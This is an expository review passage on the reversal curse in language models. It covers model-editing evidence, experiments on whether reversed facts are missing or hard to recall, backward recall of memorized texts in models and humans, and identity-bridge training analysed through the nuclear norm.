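This is probably because all four new terms adjust the value that the layer writes at the subject's last token, and none creates an entry under the object's key. An open reverse question doesn't contain the subject, so the model can't retrieve the improved value, however well it encodes the inverse relation. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead describes an editor for masked diffusion models that installs keys from both sides of the statement.

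### How much an edit reveals about storage

ROME's successful edits are some evidence that training stores facts in middle MLP layers under their subjects, but weaker evidence than they appear. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that edits also work in layers other than those where causal tracing places the fact, and that the tracing results don't help identify the best layer to edit.

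Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a more extreme case. They started with 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that an earlier method had linked to truthfulness. The best possible edit to these heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning all the heads did. But editing 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well, so the first result is not good evidence that the original 16 matter. Editing a single head was as effective for 5 of the 24 heads they tried. The experiment concerned truthfulness and attention rather than facts and MLP layers, but the same reasoning applies. A change at one point can override what the rest of the network contributes, wherever training stored the original information.

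ROME writes each edit under the subject's key because Meng and colleagues designed it that way, and its formula all but guarantees that an unrelated key will give the same output as before. ROME's failure on reverse queries therefore can't prove that pre-training also stores facts in one direction, but it does show that the rest of the network doesn't pass the change on to those queries.

Fine-tuning and MEND are more informative here because neither writes to a key that the experimenters chose. Both use the gradient of a forward statement, and both barely changed the reverse answers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) also examined unedited facts in a small transformer trained from scratch. Prompts for the same fact produced similar keys and values in an MLP layer, while a different fact had a clearly separate pair. This gives some support to the picture of keys and values,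 though it doesn't test the reverse direction.

Berglund and colleagues cited the work on editing and factual recall as circumstantial evidence and presented their own experiments as the direct test.

### Was the result to be expected?

When those experiments were announced in September 2023, some interpretability researchers commented online that they were not surprised. They thought training on "A is B" builds a lookup from A to B. A lookup from B to A would, in their view, use different parameters, and training the first would produce no gradient to build the second. One of them saw no reasonable way for a transformer to implement the symmetry. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023), a blog post from the following month, similarly treated the curse as a property of knowledge lookup rather than a failure of reasoning. Models easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, which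 supports that distinction.

Others replied that the one-way flow is a choice, and that training on reversed text should remove the problem. The commenters who had expected the curse agreed that this would probably work, but objected that it would not show whether a model can get from one order to the other by itself. One of the paper's authors said this was the question they cared about. The same group had found that models can combine facts from separate training documents without seeing them in the prompt, and they wanted to know which inferences of this kind models cannot make.

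The lookup argument explains well why the reverse entry doesn't appear by default, but it goes too far if it is taken to mean that transformers cannot implement the symmetry. In the family-tree models of *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, even an edit to one direction carried over to the other.

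## Is the reversed fact missing or only hard to recall?

If a model looks up facts by their subject, training on "A is B" stores nothing under B, so the reversed fact is missing. Calderon and colleagues argue that large models trained on web text have the reversed fact but often fail to recall it.

The two positions predict different results on reverse queries:

| Test | No link from B to A | A link that is hard to use |
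|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Close to zero | Low, but better with repeated tries or more computation |
| Probability of the right answer | No higher than for a comparable wrong answer | Higher, even if another answer comes first |
| Recognition | At chance, unless the model can work forwards from the A it sees | Above chance |

A model's weights may contain enough information to identify A from B even if they store no link from B to A. In principle, one could measure how strongly the model predicts B from each candidate for A, then apply Bayes' rule to find the right one. The dispute is about whether the model can produce A when given only B.

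### GPT-4 and the parents of celebrities

The first evidence from a deployed model is consistent with the reversed fact being either missing or hard to recall. Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time and, when given the parent, named the child 33% of the time. The first figure covers roughly 2,000 questions, apparently one for each parent of 1,000 celebrities. The second covers only the 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so on those pairs the comparison is between 100% and 33%.

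Selecting only pairs that GPT-4 answered correctly in the forward direction creates part of the gap. If the two directions were equally hard and success in one were unrelated to success in the other, GPT-4 would have scored 100% forward and about 79% in reverse on the selected pairs. It actually scored 33% in reverse, so selection can't be the main reason for the gap.

The scoring was generous in the reverse direction. The researchers asked GPT-4 to name any child of the parent, repeated each question ten times in case it named a sibling, and counted a single correct answer as a success. They also report a rate of 28%, apparently from counting every answer separately, so the extra tries added only about five points. This hints slightly that the missing names were not merely hard to recall, because repeated sampling should then have turned up more of them. But the prompt also told the model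 to reply "I don't know" when it had no answer, and many of the ten replies may have been "I don't know".

Refusals don't explain the whole difference. Berglund and colleagues also tested Llama-1 models, which had not received the kind of fine-tuning that may have made GPT-4 more likely to refuse. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

The parents' obscurity is harder to rule out as an explanation. Every reverse query in this test starts from someone who is mostly known for having a famous child. Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name appears in far less text than Tom Cruise's, so a model may struggle with any question that starts from her name. A cleaner test would use pairs of people who are equally well known. Shared surnames, however, probably make the gap look smaller. They help more in reverse, when the model has to name the famous child, because there are fewer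 famous people called Lawrence than obscure ones.

GPT-4's training text is also unknown, which matters most for deciding whether the reversed fact is missing or only hard to recall. If no sentence in that text put Pfeiffer before her son, GPT-4 may have no link from her to him. If several did, it probably has the link and failed to use it.

### Separating storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues designed a test to tell these cases apart. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the band Love and Money was formed by the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of another band, Friends Again. Love and Money comes first in the article, so it is A and Paterson is B.

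To test whether a model has stored the fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to the word "bassist" and ask it to continue. They also try the same text followed by a question about the bassist's name. Each model answers eight times, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either version are correct. The model has to answer without *thinking* (generating intermediate text first), which is meant to exclude facts it could work out from other knowledge.

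The recall test removes the article. Two differently worded forward questions ask for the bassist, and two differently worded reverse questions ask for the band. A model counts as knowing a fact in a given direction only if it answers both questions for that direction correctly. Each question also has a multiple-choice version with four options.

The researchers tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but when answering without thinking, they failed at least one of the four recall questions for 26% to 34% of them. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the forward direction and 74% in reverse. All 13 models date from 2025, so the gap may be smaller in newer ones.

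On multiple-choice questions, the disadvantage disappeared. Nine models did better in reverse than forward, and the other four did about equally well. Calderon and colleagues reason that a model with no association from B to A should struggle in every format. Because the models could pick out the right answer, the researchers conclude that the association exists and the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

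Thinking also narrowed the gap between forward and reverse queries in nine of the 13 models. GPT-5 gained 12 points on forward queries and 19 on reverse ones, which reduced the difference from nine points to two. The exceptions were Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that did no worse in reverse without thinking.

These results depend on what "encoded" means. Both encoding tasks give the model text about A and test whether it produces B, so passing them shows only that the model has a forward link, not that it can get from Paterson's name to the band. A fact with no reverse link would therefore count as encoded, and the model's failure on the reverse query would count as a failure of recall.

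Calderon and colleagues recognize that selecting encoded facts might favour forward queries, because the encoding task and forward queries have the same answer. They repeated the analysis on all the facts and got the same pattern, including on multiple-choice questions. This addresses that bias but doesn't test whether the reverse link exists. They had no reverse version of the encoding task, because its answer would be A, which often appears in the article's text, frequently as the title. The case for a two-way association therefore rests on the results from multiple choice and thinking.

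### Multiple choice after one-way training

Nobody knows which orders of a fact a model has read in web text. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* by using the celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues. They fine-tuned chat models on the name-first and description-first groups, leaving out facts that appeared in both orders. Each multiple-choice question had four options from the same group, so a model could not reject an option just because it was unfamiliar.

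| Model | Order in training | Free recall, forward | Free recall, reverse | Multiple choice, forward | Multiple choice, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Name first | 92.3% | 0.3% | 65.3% | 64.8% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Description first | 93.6% | 6.5% | 26.8% | 28.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Name first | 91.5% | 0.6% | 74.7% | 75.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Description first | 94.2% | 5.8% | 22.3% | 24.2% |
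| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Name first | 94.8% | 3.3% | 76.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Description first | 95.8% | 5.5% | 26.7% | 24.1% |

(The free-recall scores measure how many of the correct answer's words appear in the response, so a wrong description can still earn a few points.)

The name-first results resemble those of Calderon and colleagues. The models could almost never produce the name from the description, but they usually picked it from a list. The description-first results are stranger because the models failed to recognize the name even in the direction they had learned. They could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" almost every time when asked directly, but did no better than guessing when the same name was one of four options.

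The name and the description occurred together in training equally often in both groups, but only the name-first group benefited. This rules out the explanation that a model picks the right option merely because the two occurred together.

Lin and colleagues propose that models have a bias towards recalling facts from names. A multiple-choice question about a person always contains at least one name, either in the question or among the options. If the training text put names first, the model can use each name to recall a description and compare it with the question. If the training text put descriptions first, the names don't help the model recall the descriptions, and it doesn't start from the description instead, even though that would work.

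Researchers tested this by asking four fine-tuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. The fact began with a name in 70.5% to 100% of the answers, depending on the model and the type of question. The original chat models began the fact with a name in 90.9% to 99.8% of their answers about 149 real celebrities. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him, although the right answer, Uriah Hawthorne, was also an option. It had attached the description to the wrong name instead of using it to find the right one.

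Written answers are limited evidence about how a model retrieves a fact, because English sentences about people often start with their names anyway. Lin and colleagues also measured how strongly the model's answer depended on attention to each part of the question, by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. In the middle and later layers of two Llama 2 models, the answer depended more on attention to names than to descriptions, whether the names were in the question or among the options.

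Names are usually shorter than descriptions, so the researchers tested whether length caused the pattern. They invented names like "Archibald Wolfgang Montgomery Beauregard Fitzwilliam the Third", which were slightly longer than the descriptions on average, and the pattern remained. The bias also extends beyond people. Models trained on invented books succeeded on multiple-choice questions only when the training text put the title before the plot.

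The bias may come from ordinary writing. In a sample of English Wikipedia, 76.9% of the valid sentences that named a person used the name as the grammatical subject. Lin and colleagues did not confirm that this causes the bias, which would require training models on text with a different share of such sentences.

Further training didn't remove the bias either. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed near chance even after twenty passes through the description-first facts instead of three. Practice questions with answers helped the models only with the people in those questions. Training the smaller Llama 2 model on a fill-in-the-blank task raised its free recall of names from descriptions to 92.1% for the name-first group, but its multiple-choice accuracy on description-first facts stayed at about 25%.

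### Working forwards from the options

A strong objection to treating multiple-choice success as evidence of a reverse link is that the options of a reverse question include A, so a model that can get from A to B can check whether A fits without having a reverse link.

Suppose a model has learned only that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and must pick the film's director from four names listed after the question. When the model processes "Daphne Barrington", its MLP layers can add what training stored under her name, including the film. Attention can then match the film with the title earlier in the prompt. The other three names bring up different descriptions, so the model chooses Barrington without having to recall her name from the film's title.

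Answering a multiple-choice question is a small version of the search over candidates that Bayes' rule would require, with four names to compare instead of every possible name, as in an open question.

Forward checking doesn't have to be reliable to produce the observed scores. If a model confirms the right option a fraction $q$ of the time and otherwise guesses among all four, its accuracy is

$$q+\frac{1-q}{4}$$

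The smaller Llama 2 model scored 64.8% on name-first reverse questions, which corresponds to $q\approx0.53$. It scored 92.3% when recalling the description from the name, so it had more than enough forward knowledge.

A good control is to have a model choose between names that are not in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues did this with the same celebrities, and their fine-tuned Gemini model scored close to zero on reverse queries. The two experiments used different models, and Gemini's bias toward familiar answers also lowered its score. Still, the difference fits the forward-checking prediction that a name helps when it is in the prompt.

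The description-first results are further evidence that models don't store a two-way association. If learning "A is B" linked A and B in both directions, models should recognize the pair whichever came first in training. They recognized it only when the question or the answer options contained a name that had come first in training.

However, forward checking alone doesn't explain why the models also failed forward multiple-choice questions in that group, since they could have recalled the name directly from the description in the question. The bias towards names has to explain those failures.

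Writing out the recalled fact also had mixed effects. On name-first reverse questions, it lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 56.5% for the smaller Llama 2 model and from 72.3% to 33.0% for a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model. If the models were checking every option, the extra steps should have helped. Accuracy may have fallen because the prompt asked for a single fact, so the model had to choose one name before comparing them all. Forward checking is still the most plausible explanation, but nobody has traced it inside these models.

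The objection applies directly to the multiple-choice results of Calderon and colleagues. For the question about Paterson's band, the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can recall the members of each band and look for Paterson. The model also tends to have learned a good deal about A, because A is often the title of the article.

The wrong options may be easier to rule out in one direction than in the other. The reverse question mentions former members of Friends Again, which makes that band an unlikely answer. The forward question lists two other musicians who helped form Love and Money, and they are easier to confuse with the bassist. One example can't explain an average over 2,150 facts, but it shows how the two directions could get equal scores even if the links aren't equally strong.

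Some reverse questions also contain extra clues. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many answers, so the researchers' method adds the director's name, Paola Cortellesi. A model could then find *There's Still Tomorrow* through its director, without using the festival. This would raise scores on open reverse questions as well.

### What thinking adds

Thinking lets a model produce its own list of options. If asked which band Paterson helped to form, it could list Scottish bands of the 1980s, recall the members of each, and stop when it reaches his name. This needs only forward links and a way to generate plausible candidates.

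Calderon and colleagues considered three other explanations for the gains from thinking: more varied answers, inference from related facts, and easier access to the stored fact. They rejected more varied answers as the explanation for models trained to think, because thinking made correct answers more consistent. They favoured easier access because thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

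Forward checking would produce the same two results. A model that checks its candidates should choose the right one more consistently, and it can check them only if it has the forward fact, which the encoding test measures. The shrinking gap in GPT-5 therefore shows that thinking helps the model reach A, but not that it does so through a link from B.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined what models write while they think about simple factual questions. They found that this text tends to list candidate answers, recall related facts or describe a plan for searching, and rarely contains step-by-step deductions. Forward checking requires the candidate answers and the related facts.

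The experiments also show that producing candidates can't be the only benefit of intermediate text. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another when repetitions of "Let me think." replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's intermediate text. Repeating the phrase helped more than including it once, so the additional computation seems to matter even without candidates in the text.

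In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts from the intermediate text and gave them to the model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the improvement from thinking. They had removed statements that directly answered the question, but the correct answer could still appear elsewhere in the list, where the model might recognize it. They did not separate forward from reverse queries, so the experiments can't show how much of GPT-5's improvement on reverse queries came from checking candidates.

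### Why invented facts and web facts differ

When a model has read an invented fact in only one order, the evidence suggests that the reversed fact is missing rather than hard to recall. Models almost never produce it in free recall, and in tests by Berglund and colleagues they gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. They seem to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when they can work forwards from a name. Any trace of the reversed fact too weak for these tests to detect would be of little use.

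GPT-5's 74% on reverse queries is so far above these results that it must have another source, most likely training text that stated the facts in the other order. Calderon and colleagues define the direction of a fact by a single Wikipedia passage, but other texts may state the same fact in a different order. An article about Paterson, for example, would probably name him before the band. A "reverse" query about such a fact is a forward query for some of the training text.

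Related facts may also help a model answer the reversed question indirectly, as Lampinen and colleagues suspected had happened with their nonsense-word data. Real people and places have many more related facts than invented celebrities do.

The reverse failures of web-trained models are therefore probably a mixture. Some facts appeared in only one order and have no reverse link. Others also appeared a few times in the reverse order, which created a link that a short question doesn't reliably trigger. "Hard to recall" describes this second kind of failure well, and models have trouble with weakly learned facts in general. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages, almost as many as the 99.5% from the most-visited ones. Without thinking, though, it could recall only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the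 most-visited ones.

Reliable recall in both directions would not show that a model holds a single two-way association, since Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of separate entries in models that had learned to reverse facts. To tell whether a reversed fact is missing or only hard to recall, researchers would need to know the order in which the fact appeared in the training text. Berglund and colleagues suggested a way to find this out for the open models GPT-J and Bloom. Earlier work had located the entities mentioned in these models' training data, and the same records could identify real facts that occur in only one order. Researchers could then query a model about those facts in reverse and compare the probabilities it assigns to candidate answers, without showing it the candidates. This would test for a reverse link in a model with ordinary pre-training.

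## Why can models continue a memorized text but not recite what came before?

A model trained many times on a poem may be able to recite it from start to finish but fail to produce the line before a given one. Unlike a fact, a memorized text doesn't need a subject, object or relation to connect neighbouring lines. They are connected by their order, and each line serves as the cue for the next. Here A is the earlier line and B the later one, so in a reverse query the model is given B and must produce A.

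Testing memorized text avoids some of the complications of testing facts, because the order of lines in a poem is fixed and a line that occurs only once has only one line before it. The explanations based on the training objective and the gradient still apply.

In the US national anthem, "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there" comes just before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". To recite the earlier line when given the later one, a model has to begin with "Gave", which is not the word that follows the later line in the anthem. Once it has the first few words, ordinary forward recall should supply the rest, so the main difficulty is finding the start. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues point out in *RECALL* (2025) that trying every possible line with Bayes' rule is not feasible, because the number of possible lines grows exponentially with their length. With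 a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens.

### GPT-4 on novels, poems and idioms

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between June and September 2023. They took pairs of consecutive sentences from Jane Austen's six novels, gave the model one sentence and asked for the other. Each sentence had to be 50 to 300 characters long, which excluded short ones like "What is his name?" and left 2,873 pairs from *Pride and Prejudice*. They ran a similar test with 233 well-known pairs of lines from Chinese poems.

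| Text | Model | Next sentence or line | Preceding sentence or line |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pride and Prejudice* | GPT-3.5 | 14.4% | 0.5% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | GPT-4 | 65.9% | 0.8% |
| Austen's other five novels | GPT-3.5 | 4.3% to 7.2% | 0.07% to 0.8% |
| Austen's other five novels | GPT-4 | 31.7% to 42.7% | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| Chinese poems | GPT-3.5 | 33.0% | 2.1% |
| Chinese poems | GPT-4 | 66.5% | 7.3% |

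GPT-4 knew *Pride and Prejudice* far better than GPT-3.5 did, but this barely helped it recall preceding sentences.

Another test used 2,244 common four-character Chinese idioms, each with one character missing. Allen-Zhu and Li report that GPT-4 filled the gap correctly 17.6% of the time when the first character was missing, 36.1% for the second, 76.7% for the third and 90.6% for the last. It was always given the other three characters, but the number that came before the gap rose from zero to three. Some of the trend may come from the idioms themselves, since their last characters may be easier to guess.

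*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* found a similar pattern in models trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides. The 2026 study split 100 tokens of context between the text before a gap and the text after it. Recall improved as more of the context came before the gap, and dropped sharply when little or none did. The text after the gap still helped, since replacing it with unrelated text lowered recall, but replacing the text before the gap lowered recall more.

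Allen-Zhu and Li left out Shakespeare's sonnets and less familiar Chinese poems because ChatGPT could hardly continue them forwards. Tests of newer models also need to check forward recall. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the first verse of couplets by two classical Persian poets and asked for the second. It completed 44.5% of the couplets by Hafez but only 2.6% of those by Saadi. If it failed to recall the verse before one of Saadi's, we would therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of direction.

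The GPT-4 scores are from 2023, but later models also failed. Allen-Zhu and Li report that their counterexamples still held for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.0, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) also shows GPT-4o failing to give preceding lines of Chinese poems that LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, gets right. These results are selected examples rather than repeats of the full tests, and the newest model dates from early 2025, so the results don't show how large the gap is in current models.

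### Starting in the middle of a text

In a more controlled test, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model until it had memorized a set of Wikipedia passages. The training data also included questions and answers about 400 of the passages. The researchers tested the model on 40 others, which it had memorized without seeing any questions about them. Each question identified the passage, quoted one of its sentences and asked for the next or previous one.

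| Condition | Next sentence | Previous sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer from memory | 81.0% | 18.5% |
| Recites the passage from memory, then answers | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| Passage in the prompt | 96.0% | 79.0% |

When the model recited the passage first, both sentences were in its context, and its accuracy on previous sentences rose to about the level it reached with the passage in the prompt. The model had therefore stored the previous sentences but couldn't recall them directly. Some of the 18.5% may come from questions whose answer was the first sentence of the passage, which the model could recall from the passage's title.

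Skipping forwards was just as hard as going backwards. When asked for the first sentence of a named passage, the model was right 97.5% of the time, but it scored 5.0% on the second sentence and 0% on the last. To recite a sentence, the model seems to need the words that came immediately before it in training. The title leads to the first sentence, which leads to the second, and so on. A reverse query fails because it supplies only the text that came afterwards.

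Larger models had the same difficulty. When Zhu and colleagues asked the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 for sentences by number, it recited 17.0% of them. This rose to 95.5% when the model recited the whole passage first.

### Verse numbers as an index

The Bible is an exception. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave ChatGPT a verse and asked for the one before it in the same chapter, it could often answer by writing out intermediate steps. Given the text of Genesis 15:18, for example, a model can avoid backward recall by recalling the verse number, subtracting one, and reciting Genesis 15:17.

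This works only if the training text contains the numbers both before and after the verses. To get from the words of one verse to "Genesis 15:18", the model needs examples where the number comes after the verse, as in a quotation followed by its reference. To get from "Genesis 15:17" to the words of that verse, it needs examples where the number comes first, as in a printed Bible. If the numbers always came first, finding a verse's number would itself be a reverse query. The internet has plenty of text of both kinds.

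The label also has to identify a single passage, as "Genesis 15:18" does. The main test in *Beyond Memorization* put a numbered marker at both ends of every sentence, so the second sentence of each passage had "[1]" on either side. The model still recited only 34.5% of the sentences it was asked for, and most of its correct answers were first sentences. This is probably because every passage used the same markers, so "[1]" could lead to the second sentence of any passage.

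Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents so that models can search them in reverse. They cite ChatGPT's success with the Bible as evidence but give no accuracy figure, and they did not test the idea by training a model on numbered text.

### Repeated phrases that lead back

Nwadike and colleagues argue that ordinary repeated phrases can serve a similar purpose. If a phrase appears before A and again after B, a model that starts from B can continue to the phrase and then to A, reaching earlier text while only predicting forwards. They call this loop a self-referencing causal cycle and call the repeated words cycle tokens.

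Researchers first trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences of four numbers, such as 79, 155, 264, 79, and tested whether it could get from 264 back to 155. It did so with 100% accuracy, predicting 79 after 264 and then 155 after 79. This still worked with up to 64 other tokens on the way to the repeated one, and the model learned these longer versions much faster when its token vectors had more dimensions. A repeated token could also connect two separate training sequences.

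The method failed when the training data gave the repeated token a different continuation in that context. Suppose one sequence is P, Q, R and another is R, P, S. To get from R back to Q, the model would have to go through P, but after reading R and then P it predicts S because it was trained on the second sequence. This could easily happen in real text, where a phrase that follows a passage usually has its own continuation.

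Common phrases also have many possible continuations. When a repeated token had $n$ equally frequent continuations, the model predicted the required one about $1/n$ of the time. The words "Star-Spangled Banner" occur 73 times in the Wikipedia article about the anthem. If each occurrence had a different, equally likely continuation, the model would predict the right one only 1.4% of the time. A cycle therefore tends to produce several candidate answers instead of one.

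For this reason, Nwadike and colleagues propose asking in two steps. The user first asks the model which lines surround the given one, and the model typically writes out a long stretch of the text. The user then includes that text in a second prompt and asks which line comes before the given one. They report that this worked on all 50 famous texts they chose, with both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. (Their appendix lists 42 texts, mostly nursery rhymes, songs, poems and speeches.) GPT-4, Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all failed when asked directly for the line before "Gave proof through the night", even with prompts that encouraged step-by-step reasoning or a process of elimination.

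The two-step method works on short, famous texts, but this is only weak evidence that the models rely on cycles. In the published example, the prompt names the anthem, so the model could have recited it from the beginning, as GPT-2 did with its Wikipedia passages. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that tracing an answer to particular repeated phrases would require further study of the models' internals, and that closed training data makes this hard. They also report no overall failure rate for direct questions about the 50 texts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

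Recitation is less practical for long texts. If GPT-4 had an independent 65.9% chance of getting each next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* right, it would recite ten in a row about 1.5% of the time. It would probably do better, because each correct sentence adds context for the next, but it would also need a starting point somewhere before the target sentence. For short texts, a model that reasons before answering could carry out both steps without a special prompt.

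### Backward recall in people

Allen-Zhu and Li propose using tasks like these to tell people from language models. They estimate that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education could supply the first character of more than 80% of the idioms, compared with GPT-4's 17.6%. But they did not test any people, and they accept that reverse search can be hard for humans too. The most direct comparison would be to give people a line from a text they know by heart and ask for the line before it, but the psychological studies below use short lists and pairs.

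Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *How do we perform backward serial recall?*, timed people as they recalled short sequences. People recalled digits considerably more slowly backwards than forwards, but recalled sequences of positions in space at the same speed in both directions. An older theory holds that people recall a list backwards by repeatedly running through it forwards, each time reporting the last item not yet reported, which would resemble a model reciting a passage to find an earlier line. Only two of the 24 participants showed signs of this strategy when they spoke the digits aloud.

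A list someone has just heard is more like text in a model's prompt than knowledge in its weights. Learned word pairs are a closer match to that knowledge. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* (Chartier and Fagot, 2022) summarizes studies from the 1950s and 1960s in which people who had learned pairs of words in the order A, B could recall A when shown B. Researchers disagreed about whether the association was equally strong in both directions.

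*Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* tested whether people need practice with reversed pairs to form reverse associations. One group learned every pairing in one direction only. They made more errors on trials where the correct response conflicted with the reverse of a pair they had learned, which suggests that they had formed the reverse association without training on it. The effect persisted when a one-second delay separated the two items, so it didn't depend on seeing both at once. Models fine-tuned on invented facts in one order show no comparable sign of a reverse association.

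## Can a left-to-right model learn to reverse facts it has seen in one order only?

Two groups have trained left-to-right models to reverse facts that the training data stated in only one order. Ma and colleagues added some apparently pointless sentences to the data, and Wang and Sun changed what the model has to predict. Both results come from small or artificial settings, and both relied on more than the forward facts.

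### Sentences that state nothing new

Ma and colleagues add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information, to the forward facts and call them an identity bridge. The idea comes from *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025), which applied it to intransitivity, the failure to go straight from A to C after training on "A → B" and "B → C". Adding "B → B" let even a one-layer model do this, although accuracy fell as the number of relations grew.

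The argument for reversal also starts with a one-layer transformer. It reads an entity and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and predicts "Bob". There are $N$ couples, and no name belongs to both the A group and the B group. Ma and colleagues fix the attention so that both input tokens count equally, which gives

$$\text{logit}(y\mid s,r)=\tfrac12\,z_y^\top W(z_s+z_r),\qquad W=W_OW_V^\top$$

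where $s$ is the entity, $r$ the relation, $y$ a candidate answer and $z$ a token's vector. The matrix $W$ works like the table of links in the analysis by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, except that it is now the product of two trainable matrices.

Once this model gets every training sentence right, it can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its weights, so training has no natural end point. The proportions between the weights can still settle, and Huang and colleagues worked out where. With small enough steps, they approach a solution of

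$$\min_W\ \lVert W\rVert_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{logit(right answer)}-\text{logit(any other answer)}\geq1$$

for every training sentence. (Strictly, the proof guarantees only a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum.) The difference between the two logits is called the margin. $\lVert W\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors along its main directions.

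The nuclear norm appears because there are two matrices. Gradient descent favours small weights in both, and the cheapest way to build a given $W$ from them costs

$$\lVert W\rVert_*=\min_{W_OW_V^\top=W}\tfrac12\left(\lVert W_O\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_V\rVert_F^2\right)$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If $W$ were a single trainable matrix, training would minimize its Frobenius norm instead.

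### Why the norm fills the missing block

All the couples play the same role in the data, so the solution treats them alike. Its part for the entities consists of four blocks, and four numbers describe how each block handles a couple:

| | Input "Alice" | Input "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Extra score for "Alice" | $f$ | $g$ |
| Extra score for "Bob" | $l$ | $m$ |

"Extra" means relative to the other names in the same group. The forward fact is in $l$, and the reversed fact would be in $g$. Alice's lead over every other woman on the reverse query about Bob's wife is proportional to $g$.

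The nuclear norm of the whole matrix contains $N-1$ copies of the nuclear norm of this two-by-two table, which is

$$\sqrt{f^2+g^2+l^2+m^2+2\,|fm-gl|}$$

plus a term for group averages and the relation. Forward facts require only that $l$ be at least 1. If $l=1$ and $f=m=0$, the expression equals $1+|g|$, so any value of $g$ other than zero is a pure cost. Theorem 3.3 shows that the full solution does have $g=0$, which leaves all the women's names tied.

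The identity statements add two requirements, that $f$ and $m$ also be at least 1. If all three of the trained numbers equal 1, the cost depends on $g$ as follows:

| Value of $g$ | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

Filling the empty entry now makes the nuclear norm *smaller*. When all four numbers are 1, the two columns are identical, so the table has only one nonzero singular value. Leaving that entry empty would give it a second. In effect, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm treats "Alice" and "Bob" as much the same input and relies on the relation word to choose between the two names.

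This calculation leaves out the averages, but Theorem 3.4 proves, for the full problem, that $g$ is positive and that the right name scores higher than every other name. Both theorems assume that the problem has a single best solution. In a test with ten couples, the one-layer model stayed at its starting level on reverse queries after training on forward facts alone. When the training data also included the identity statements, the model answered every reverse query correctly, and its weights matched the predicted blocks.

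A single merged matrix would not do this, because it would keep $g$ at zero with or without the identity statements, as the Frobenius column shows.

### What the opposite vectors contribute

Ma and colleagues use opposite vectors for "husband" and "wife" and a vector of zeros for the identity relation, "name". They defend the opposite vectors as an idealized version of what models learn in pre-training, citing the finding that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

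The assumption does not help the model choose among the women, because the relation adds the same amount to each of their scores. That amount cancels out, so only $g$ affects the choice. Forward facts alone therefore fail even with the opposite vectors in place.

For the model to answer "Alice" rather than "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife, the vector for "wife" must point the opposite way to the vector for "husband". The sentence "The name of Bob is Bob" trains the model to prefer "Bob" to "Alice" when the input is Bob. The reverse query has the same input, so only the relation word can change the answer. Training on forward facts makes "husband" favour the B names over the A names, so a vector pointing the opposite way favours the A names. If "wife" instead had an unrelated vector that training had never changed, the model would answer that Bob's wife is Bob.

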